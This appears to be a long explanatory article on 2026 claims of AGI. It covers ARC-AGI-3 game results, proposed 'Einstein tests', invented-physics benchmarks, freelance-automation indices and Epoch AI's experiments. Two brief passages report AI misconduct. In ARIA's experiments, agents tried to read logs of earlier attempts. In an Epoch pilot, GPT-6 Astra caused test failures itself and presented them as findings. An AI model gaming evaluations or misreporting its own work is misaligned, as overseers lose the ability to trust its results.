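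A more serious objection is that the score doesn't account for what Astra had learned before the test. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes earlier experience into account, but the score counts only moves in the new game, so it relies on the games being too unfamiliar for earlier learning to help much. A model trained on thousands of similar games would seem to learn quickly when it was mostly recognising variations on them.

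*ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges this risk. The foundation keeps most of the games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones. Its testing policy also bars companies from storing them. These measures make it unlikely that Astra had memorised the answers, but they cannot rule out practice on similar games, and only OpenAI knows how much such practice there was.

### What Astra did in the games

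Astra's notes suggest that it did more than match games to ones it knew. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they affected one another and what it planned to do. In a game with adjustable coloured bars, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. It also noted which place on the screen controlled each operation. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

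The notes are a simple world model because they let Astra predict the result of a move before making it. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had often failed to form a general rule from the same kind of evidence.

ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs in a separate harness named PRO-LONG, and Astra used this to build its own tools. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then one to fight the guards, one to predict the patrols' movements, and one to compare those predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such help, so these results are not comparable with theirs.

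The maze is a small example of the route K. Eric Drexler described, in which a system creates a new specialised service whenever no suitable one exists. But here a single general model recognised what was missing and wrote every part. Its general ability produced the specialised programs, which would have been useless to a system that had not understood the game.

A small model has benefited from the same approach. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone prize, in June 2026, with an open model of 27 billion parameters that treats each game as a programming problem. The lab found that its handmade tools hurt the model, which did better when it improvised. This fits Richard Sutton's warning about building human expertise into AI systems.

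### Which models can do it

By November 2026 the leading models of three companies had almost perfect scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists their performance alongside that of many others:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
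| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are almost equal on the grid puzzles, but Sonnet scores 72.4% on the games and Inkling scores 2.6%. DeepSeek's model and Muse Spark Open also do far better on the puzzles than on the games. We would expect this pattern if some developers had trained their models heavily on grid puzzles without giving them a broader ability to explore and learn. However, the list does not show which harness produced each score, so differences in memory between harnesses may account for some of the gap.

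The table is also evidence against the idea that general ability arises automatically in any sufficiently capable language model. Inkling 2 Small would have been the best model on version 2 at the start of 2026, yet it can hardly play the games.

### "AGI has arrived"

On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on the model as the beginning of an era, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Bauschard, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, 2026). He presented this partly as a personal opinion and left others to decide for themselves.

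Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote without any such qualification that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia made the chips OpenAI used to train Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. Huang's interest is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, though it does not make his claim false.

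ARC Prize, whose test supplied some of the most striking evidence, declined to call Astra AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

The games are narrow in other ways too. They all take place on a small screen with a handful of controls. A player sees the effect of each move at once and can often undo it, so experimenting is easy. A new employee cannot test how a customer will react to a higher price and then undo the test. Astra has shown that a general model can learn unfamiliar rules quickly in such game conditions, which earlier models could not do. The test does not measure how well it learns when feedback is slow, hard to get or ambiguous.

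In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, tried to judge the claims by a wider range of standards. It noted that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It then compared Astra's results with older proposed tests. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. The older tests also included Steve Wozniak's coffee test, usually understood as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which asks whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do.

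The society also points out that OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came from a more capable internal model, and that Astra only helped to formalise and check it. This matters when comparing one general system with many specialised ones, because the combined achievements of several systems do not show that any one of them has all those abilities. Evidence that Astra itself is general has to come from what Astra did.

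In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing advocate of symbolic reasoning, was impressed by the result and welcomed the news that an OpenAI product was building symbolic models of the world. He denied that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI. He thought the main question was how robust the new ability would be, and he expected many failures in open-ended tasks and the best results where answers are easy to check. He added that, to his knowledge, no AI had yet managed any of the ten tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. He wrote this on launch day, before the autumn's results in mathematics, and called it very tentative.

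Astra is clearer evidence for Marcus's view that symbols are useful than for his view of how to obtain them. The published notes show a language model writing and using its own notation. They contain no sign of a separate symbolic component designed by engineers, although, as Marcus complains, outsiders know little about how the system works.

Some people accept the label because they expect less of AGI. The research firm Forrester had predicted a first stage of "competent AGI" and thought in September that it was arriving. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes this stage as a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision. Such a system is hard to distinguish from a very good tool, and it falls well short of Chollet's standard, the ability to learn anything a person can learn, as efficiently as a person does.

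### Program synthesis

Chollet has long favoured another route to that standard. He distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. The first is recognising that things look or sound alike, as when someone identifies a dog of an unfamiliar breed. Neural networks are good at this. The second is recognising that things follow the same rule even though they look nothing alike, as when a programmer sees that sorting letters and sorting invoices are the same problem. Chollet thinks that intelligence needs both and that neural networks alone are unreliable at the second.

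He proposes program synthesis, in which the system writes a short program for each new task. The invented puzzle with the blue outlines needs a program with three steps: find the separate shapes, select the closed ones and colour their insides yellow. A system could look for this program by trying every combination of operations in its library. With 100 operations and three steps, there are 100³, or a million, combinations. Each further step multiplies the number by 100, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

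Chollet would have a neural network guide the search. If it suggested the five most promising operations at each of three steps, only 5³, or 125, combinations would remain. The system would run each candidate program on the examples and keep one that reproduced all the outputs. It would then store any useful new part in the library, so that later tasks took less work. The Decoder reports that Chollet founded a laboratory, Ndea, to build such a system.

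In this design the programs are specialised tools, but the system that writes them is a general learner. Chollet therefore agrees neither with those who expect AGI to come from bigger language models nor with those who see AI as a set of fixed tools. Researchers have already tried parts of the idea. The 2020 contest winner searched for programs without a neural network to guide it, and a 2025 entry by E. Pang had a language model write Python programs and build a library of them as it went. *Schema* (2026) applies a similar approach to the unknown games of version 3.

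### How Chollet's views changed

Chollet used to be very critical of the industry's focus on language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". After o3's success on version 1, he became more positive about reasoning models because they adapt to a problem while working on it. But he still argued in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining had stopped producing real gains in generalisation.

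That claim about pretraining has held up fairly well. GPT-4.5 was far larger than its predecessors but still did badly on version 1, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models without a reasoning stage were still doing poorly on that version in March 2026. The improvement came from other methods, including the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason.

Chollet's forecasts for reasoning models were too pessimistic. In January 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that AI still needed new ideas, such as a way to separate knowledge from reasoning. They considered it science fiction for a machine to adapt efficiently enough to produce revolutionary innovations. Eight months later, Astra, a commercial model, was learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. This does not refute their whole statement, because playing a game well is far from producing a revolutionary innovation.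 But it shows that efficient adaptation, which Chollet regards as the core of intelligence, was much closer than he had thought.

Astra's success also partly supports the case for program synthesis. In PRO-LONG, Astra wrote programs for each game, tested them against what it saw and collected them in small libraries, much as Chollet's ideal programmer would. But Astra is a general language model, and it did this without the purpose-built search system that Chollet had expected to need.

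In December 2024, Chollet said people would know AGI had arrived when they could no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He has not tied AGI to a score on any one test. ARC Prize is now looking for tasks of this kind again, and is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves.

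## The Einstein test: can a model invent a theory it has not read?

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar, but their designers gave each one rules to find and a goal to reach. Scientists have no guarantee that there are rules to find, and they often have to decide for themselves what the problem is. Early in 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of AGI that is closer to scientific work. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes the test as giving an AI system everything people knew before 1911 and seeing whether it can produce general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. To pass, the system would have to combine existing knowledge into a theory that none of its sources contained.

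Five researchers from Canada, Israel, Denmark and the United States published a more detailed procedure in May 2026 and named it the Einstein Test:

1. The developers hand over the design of their system and its training procedure.
2. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough, so that nobody can prepare for it, and collects the knowledge that existed before it. The system may learn from nothing else.
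3. The testers give the system a problem that puzzled scientists at the time, such as the behaviour of light before special relativity.
4. The system may ask for experiments, and the experts supply the results if people could have obtained them in that period.

The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or better than it. The proposal does not specify how many breakthroughs a system would have to reproduce or how much time it would get.

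### Models that have read only old text

To run such a test, developers have to train a new model from scratch on old text, as several groups have done. Telling a current model to forget the last hundred years does not reliably remove later knowledge, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments*.

Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis produced GPT-1900, which was trained only on text from before 1900. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built Talkie, whose training text ends in 1930 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), they compared all three models on easy multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing scores about 25%. They also asked about historical events from before each model's cutoff, and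 counted an answer only if it gave the right year and some correct detail.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Tokens of text | School science | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | Not given | 36.7% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | Not given | 77.4% | Not tested |

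Of these projects, only Machina Mirabilis counts as an attempt at Hassabis's test. Talkie cannot be tested on discovering relativity, because its training text includes fifteen years of writing about it. TypewriterLM could be, but Luo and colleagues tested its knowledge and its leaks, not its ability to invent theories. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) cite Machina Mirabilis as an attempt but conclude that no AI system has so far introduced a new principle or mathematical framework in physics.

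GPT-1900 would probably have failed even if language models in general could pass the test, because a model that misses most easy science questions has little chance of rebuilding the theory of gravity. Talkie is stronger but still limited. Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, writes that a clever person from the 1930s could learn to program in Python, but Talkie cannot really do so.

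More computing power would not solve this, because the supply of old text is finite. TypewriterLM's developers had 54 billion tokens and went over them about two and a half times, while Bloomberg had more than ten times as much text for its financial model. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from one collection of Harvard Library books, and all of it is in English. Einstein published in German, so the training text may lack much of the physics he built on. *Introducing talkie*, the developers' announcement of Talkie, mentions plans for a model at the level of GPT-3, but GPT-3 dates from 2020.

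Leaks create the opposite risk, that a model passes because the answer was in its training text. Library catalogues often date a journal by the year the series began, so later volumes of old journals ended up in TypewriterLM's training text. The model learned from them about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Talkie could name the US president of 1936, although its developers had avoided reading scanned pages with modern AI tools, which can insert present-day facts into old documents.

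Teaching a model to converse can also give it modern knowledge. GPT-1900 learned from replies that current language models had written. Luo and colleagues instead built every reply from the words of an old document and a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Even then, one version of TypewriterLM showed some knowledge of 0.6% of the later events they asked about. That rate is low, but a single leaked encyclopedia article on relativity could invalidate the test.

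The person who writes the prompt can also give away the answer. Einstein's decisive idea about gravity was that someone falling from a roof feels no weight, so asking a model what that person would feel gives it most of the idea. The designers of the Einstein Test warn that testers know in hindsight which facts mattered and may draw attention to them.

### Disguising a known discovery

A cheaper approach is to use a modern model and disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark ideas into puzzles without the technical terms. This works only if the model does not recognise the idea behind the puzzle.

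Special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905, shows what there is to recognise. Physicists had thought that light travelled through a medium, the ether, and expected its measured speed to vary with the Earth's motion. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for this variation and did not find it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it contract by just enough to hide the effect. Physicists also had a formula for the time t′ of an observer moving at speed v:

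$$t' = \frac{t - \frac{v}{c^2}x}{\sqrt{1 - \frac{v^2}{c^2}}}$$

Here t and x are the time and position of an event for an observer at rest, and c is the speed of light. While ten hours pass for that observer, a clock moving at 60% of the speed of light advances only eight. Henri Poincaré and Einstein used the same formula but interpreted it differently. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, notes that Poincaré had regarded t′ as "fictitious time", whereas Einstein took it to be time itself.

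*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) tested whether a language model can recognise a reinterpretation of this kind. An open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters chose between two explanations in each of five cases. One case concerned distant exploding stars that look fainter than expected, either because the expansion of the universe is speeding up or because dust dims them. The model received each case with its real names, then with every name replaced. One of the renamed versions also included how well each explanation fitted the data. The table shows how often the model picked the reinterpretation, where guessing would score 50%.

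| Case | Real names | Renamed, with statistics | Renamed, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two cases made up for the test | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Without the names, the model did no better than chance except on relativity, whose formula is recognisable whatever the letters stand for. The researchers conclude that the model behaved as though it was recalling the episodes rather than judging them. This fits the historical cases, but renaming also lowered the model's score on the two made-up cases, which had no history to recall, so meaningful words may help in some way besides memory. The test also used only one, fairly small model and ran only twelve trials per case in each version.

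Larger models have shown signs of recall too. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) had 2025 models, including o3 and GPT-5, retrace the research behind 30 neuroscience papers. The models did worse on papers published after they were trained.

### Worlds with invented laws

Researchers can avoid both leaks and memory by inventing laws of nature that no book contains. Zhang wrote plain descriptions of three worlds. In the first, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so a block moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops the moment they let go. The second follows Aristotle's physics, which appears in training data almost entirely as an example of error. In the third, "Decay World", every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second, including the swing of a spring, the heat of a sealed cup, the spin of a top and the size of an orbit.

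The model received ten to twelve observations from a world and had to find that world's rules without using terms from modern physics. It then restated the rules precisely, predicted the outcomes of new situations and looked for mistakes in its own work. Each step ran in a fresh session where the model had access only to its earlier answers. An attempt passed only if the rules and all the predictions were right. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to form an orderly system.

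| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force produces speed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Some of these failures are less serious than they look. In the first world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five attempts, but in three of them its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. In Aristotle's world, Claude's use of the word "denser" counted against it in the human audit because density was a forbidden concept.

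The failures in Decay World are more revealing. The models made 60 numerical predictions and always got the direction of change right, but they got the amount wrong 23 times. Usually they had described the unfamiliar law and then slipped back into ordinary physics when calculating. For example, a spring that swings 10 cm at first will swing 10 × 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 3.7 cm, after 100 seconds in this world. A model that assumes the spring's energy, rather than its swing, shrinks by 1% a second will get 6.1 cm, because the size of the swing is proportional to the square root of the energy. In at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained an error, the model's own review reported none.

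Zhang's models worked from a fixed list of observations, while ARIA, a British research funding agency, let models do experiments. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a system called Albert, in which a language model plays several roles. Albert explores a simulated world, proposes hypotheses, chooses one to test, runs the experiment and repeats the cycle for up to 24 hours. The five worlds covered chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each had three to six simulated instruments and about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth.

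Albert discovered all five rules of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5, but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini found every rule in the cause-and-effect world, while GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, genetics or physics world. The scoring was generous, because ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong rules. In early runs, agents sometimes tried to read the logs of previous attempts, so ARIA isolated each run.

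These results are evidence for the general path to AGI, because the models were ordinary commercial ones and the instruments took measurements but contained no theory. In a separate task, finding the best mixture of 40 compounds, ARIA also let Albert write its own programs and keep notes on good strategies, but this helped surprisingly little.

Newer models clearly do better in ARIA's worlds, where scores rose considerably over the six months before June 2026, the latest period the published results cover. Zhang's scores also come from models of spring 2026. Two of these, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, had failed at the ARC-AGI-3 games that their companies' newer models mastered within months. Zhang's results therefore probably understate what current models can do, though success in those games does not show that a model would avoid the mistakes in Decay World.

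A third kind of experiment tests whether a system that predicts well has found the law behind its predictions. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted orbits without recovering Newton's law of gravity. Orbits are so regular that a network can learn how planets usually move without learning that the force between two bodies falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Zahavy cites the work as evidence that a model can fit the data and still miss the underlying structure. The result is more directly a warning about specialised predictors, because the network had learned to continue orbits, whereas Albert had to propose rules and design experiments that could prove them wrong.

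### The argument that language models cannot make the leap

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on AlphaProof, argues that language models are good at induction and rapidly mastering deduction, but that their structure prevents them from performing the abduction that a new scientific theory requires. In deduction, you know that rain wets the street and that it has rained, so you conclude that the street is wet. In induction, you see wet streets after many showers and conclude that rain wets them. In abduction, you find the street wet on a cloudless morning and guess that a cleaning lorry has passed.

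General relativity is his main example, because Einstein had almost no unexplained data to work from. In Newton's physics, a falling body obeys

$$m_i\, a = m_g\, g$$

where a is its acceleration and g is the strength of gravity. The inertial mass m<sub>i</sub> measures how strongly the body resists acceleration, and the gravitational mass m<sub>g</sub> measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. If the two are equal, they cancel and everything falls at the same rate. Experiments had confirmed that they were equal to about one part in a billion, though Newton's theory gave no reason why they should be. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found hardly any errors to reduce.

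In 1907, Einstein imagined that a person falling from a roof would feel weightless. Conversely, a physicist in a lift accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects hit the floor just as they do on Earth. If gravity and acceleration are equivalent in this way, the equality of inertial and gravitational mass is no longer a coincidence. Zahavy believes that Einstein reached this idea by simulating a bodily experience, and that a model trained only on text cannot do this.

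Zahavy is much more optimistic about the next step. He thinks a modern language model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. It might even avoid a mistake that Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann made in 1913 and that took two years to correct. They had nearly the right equations but wrongly believed that these didn't match Newton's law when gravity is weak.

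If Zahavy is right about where the difficulty lies, Hassabis's 1911 cutoff is too late. Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, so a complete library from before 1911 would already contain the leap. A model that then produced general relativity would have achieved something remarkable, but mostly through the kind of reasoning Zahavy thinks machines can already do. To test whether a model can make the leap itself, the library would have to end before 1907.

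The leading models now solve nearly all of the ARC-AGI puzzles, which Zahavy says require an abductive leap because they provide too few examples for statistics and no instructions to reason from. By his own description, then, the models can make at least small leaps, which undermines his claim that abduction is structurally impossible for language models. This leaves only the part of his argument about imagined physical experience.

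Even in physics, some new ideas did not start from physical experience. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives several examples. Physicists proposed the charm quark because it would cancel out certain reactions that their theory otherwise allowed. They expected a Higgs particle below a certain energy because their equations would break down without one. In both cases the mathematics came first and the experiments followed years later. This reasoning is much closer to what AI has done in mathematics in 2026, although the researchers know of no discovery system that works within a formal physical theory.

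### Choosing what to work on

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three groups: new solutions and predictions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. AI has produced many results in the first group, such as AlphaFold's protein structures, and some in the second, such as a formula for how dark matter is concentrated. They find none in the third group, which includes general relativity.

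They think the cause is the difficulty of judging which of many new ideas is worth years of work, rather than a lack of creativity. Models have already surprised mathematicians with unexpected constructions, and "novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space," they write. Good physicists develop a feeling for which ideas are worth pursuing but rarely write it down, so models have little to learn it from. Training also discourages revolutionary ideas, because it rewards answers that look sensible to most experts, and revolutionary ideas look wrong to most experts at first.

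This explanation fits the year's successes in mathematics, where people had usually picked the problems and, for the Riemann hypothesis, also the starting ideas. Unlike Zahavy's explanation, it gives no reason to think that general models have reached a limit, because better training might correct poor judgement about research questions.

A common reply to both arguments is that human discovery is mostly recombination too. James Clerk Maxwell started from the known laws of electricity and magnetism and added a term that one of them needed for consistency. As Zhang recounts, the completed equations predicted that light is an electromagnetic wave. Einstein drew on Ernst Mach's criticism of Newton, on Maxwell's example of a field theory and on a geometry of curved spaces that Grossmann helped him use. If these count as inventions, a machine's new combination of old ideas should count as well.

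This is a good answer to the objection that AI "only recombines", but it does not answer Shalyt and colleagues, because many physicists had the same material in 1907 and hardly any of them saw what to do with it.

Another reply is that the failures so far prove very little. Few physicists have ever produced a theory comparable to general relativity, so a system could match human breadth and still fail the Einstein test. Models trained only on text from before the theory are far too weak to represent today's best systems, whose training data includes it. Researchers can test strong models fairly only in invented worlds, where the number of laws the models discover has been rising.

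Simulated worlds, however, have laws that someone knows to be discoverable. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day find the laws of artificial worlds and rediscover relativity from text that predates it, but produce no comparable new theory of the real world. They suggest the obstacle may then be physics itself, because the undiscovered laws could be too complicated to state simply or impossible to test.

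## Freelance projects and research work: from defined tasks to whole jobs

Most jobs require people to combine many small tasks into something a customer will pay for. If AI is only a tool, it should do the small tasks well, but people should still have to combine them. An architect might use it to draw a window or add up a table of costs, but would still have to turn the pieces into a design. Researchers can test this prediction by giving a model the whole project to complete without human help.

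### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, assembled 240 projects that professionals had already completed. The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought 207 of them from freelancers, whom they recruited by advertising in 43 of the 64 categories of work on the platform Upwork. Most of the others came from people whose digital work the researchers had found online. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, so the agents compete with experienced people. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis.

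Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished version. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. The agent receives the brief and a reference image with the ring's specifications. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects were very large.

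Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Agreement was easy in 2025, when nearly all the agents' work failed, and Mazeika and colleagues expect the rate to fall as that work becomes more complex.

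The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Work that falls just short gets no credit, so a rate of 40% means that the agent could have replaced the professional on 40% of the projects, not that it did 40% of the work on each. All projects count equally, whatever they cost. The best agent of 2025 completed 2.5% of the 240 projects, which made up only 1.2% of the total value.

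### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The automation rate rose quickly in the following year. The figures for early and mid-2026 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and those for November from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
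| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better harnesses account for part of the rise. In the mid-2026 tests, each model had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs for drawing, 3D modelling, video, sound and documents. A second agent acted as a demanding client, inspecting the work and sending it back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. By comparison, the median project had cost a human client $200.

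In October 2025 these results supported the shovel view almost completely. By November 2026 a single model could complete four in ten projects, from the brief to a product that a client would accept. It relied on conventional software for much of the work, but it had to choose the programs and combine their output, which people would do under the shovel view.

The index still leaves out much of what freelancers do. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that every brief and its files contained enough information to finish the work, so somebody had already worked out what the client wanted, which can be the hardest part of a commission. They also excluded projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the result succeeds. They point out that even a score of 100% would not show how well an agent does the excluded work.

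They also explain why breadth matters. When electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, those people learned other jobs, which the calculators could not do. A system that could do all of today's remote work, without having trained for these particular projects, could probably learn the new jobs too.

### Why projects fail

Many of the agents' failures in 2025 were crude. Of the projects they delivered, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted files and 14.8% were inconsistent, with some having several of these faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other work, a house looked different from one picture to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and code for interactive charts.

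By mid-2026 the faults were harder to see. Fable 5's ring looked good, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model and an attractive picture that an image generator had made separately from the model.

A common cause is that agents are poor at checking their own work, especially when they have to look at it, listen to it or try it out. The Center for AI Safety found the same weakness when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until it accepted older models' projects at the same rate as people did, then used it on newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes to notice that the bathroom picture is a fake, and current agents don't do this reliably.

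Judging by accepted work, Fable 5.2 seems far better, but it may fail in different ways. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) writes that its weak spots are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. He calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

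### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has looked more closely at what is missing by giving models its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first large round, in October, when six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that each model received about as much background as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

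The graders scored the work against a list of requirements they would also apply to an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

Hong and colleagues warn that the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones, so this result does not put them two-thirds of the way to automation. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled a reader who trusted the tidy parts of the report.

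*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports Epoch's second round, published in November. Graded by hand against the employee standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models reached the standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is similar to the problem with the AI judge of freelance projects.

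The gap of 17 points is surprising because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Fable 5.2's score of 174 on that index was a record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Many benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to grade, so they can fail to test the judgement that Epoch's work requires. But Epoch's tasks are only one sample of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law and biology, though it did badly at software engineering. Two models can therefore be equally general on average and still suit quite different jobs.

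Automation at Epoch has so far proceeded much as the shovel view predicts. The researchers dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this task, while its staff decide what the chart should show.

A related experiment tested whether models can carry out a whole AI research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models could measure their results, as in mathematics, but each trial was much slower and more expensive than checking a proof. They also had to decide which ideas to try, which requires the kind of judgement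 that Shalyt and colleagues think AI lacks in physics.

### METR's measure of task length

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure of how much work a model can do without help. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing, and calls this the model's 50% time horizon.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering and AI research. A review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explains that people attempted them first, with extra pay for speed or success and a limit of eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, because the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2. The models then attempt the same tasks with no time limit, and METR fits a curve to their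 successes and failures. One way to write it is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

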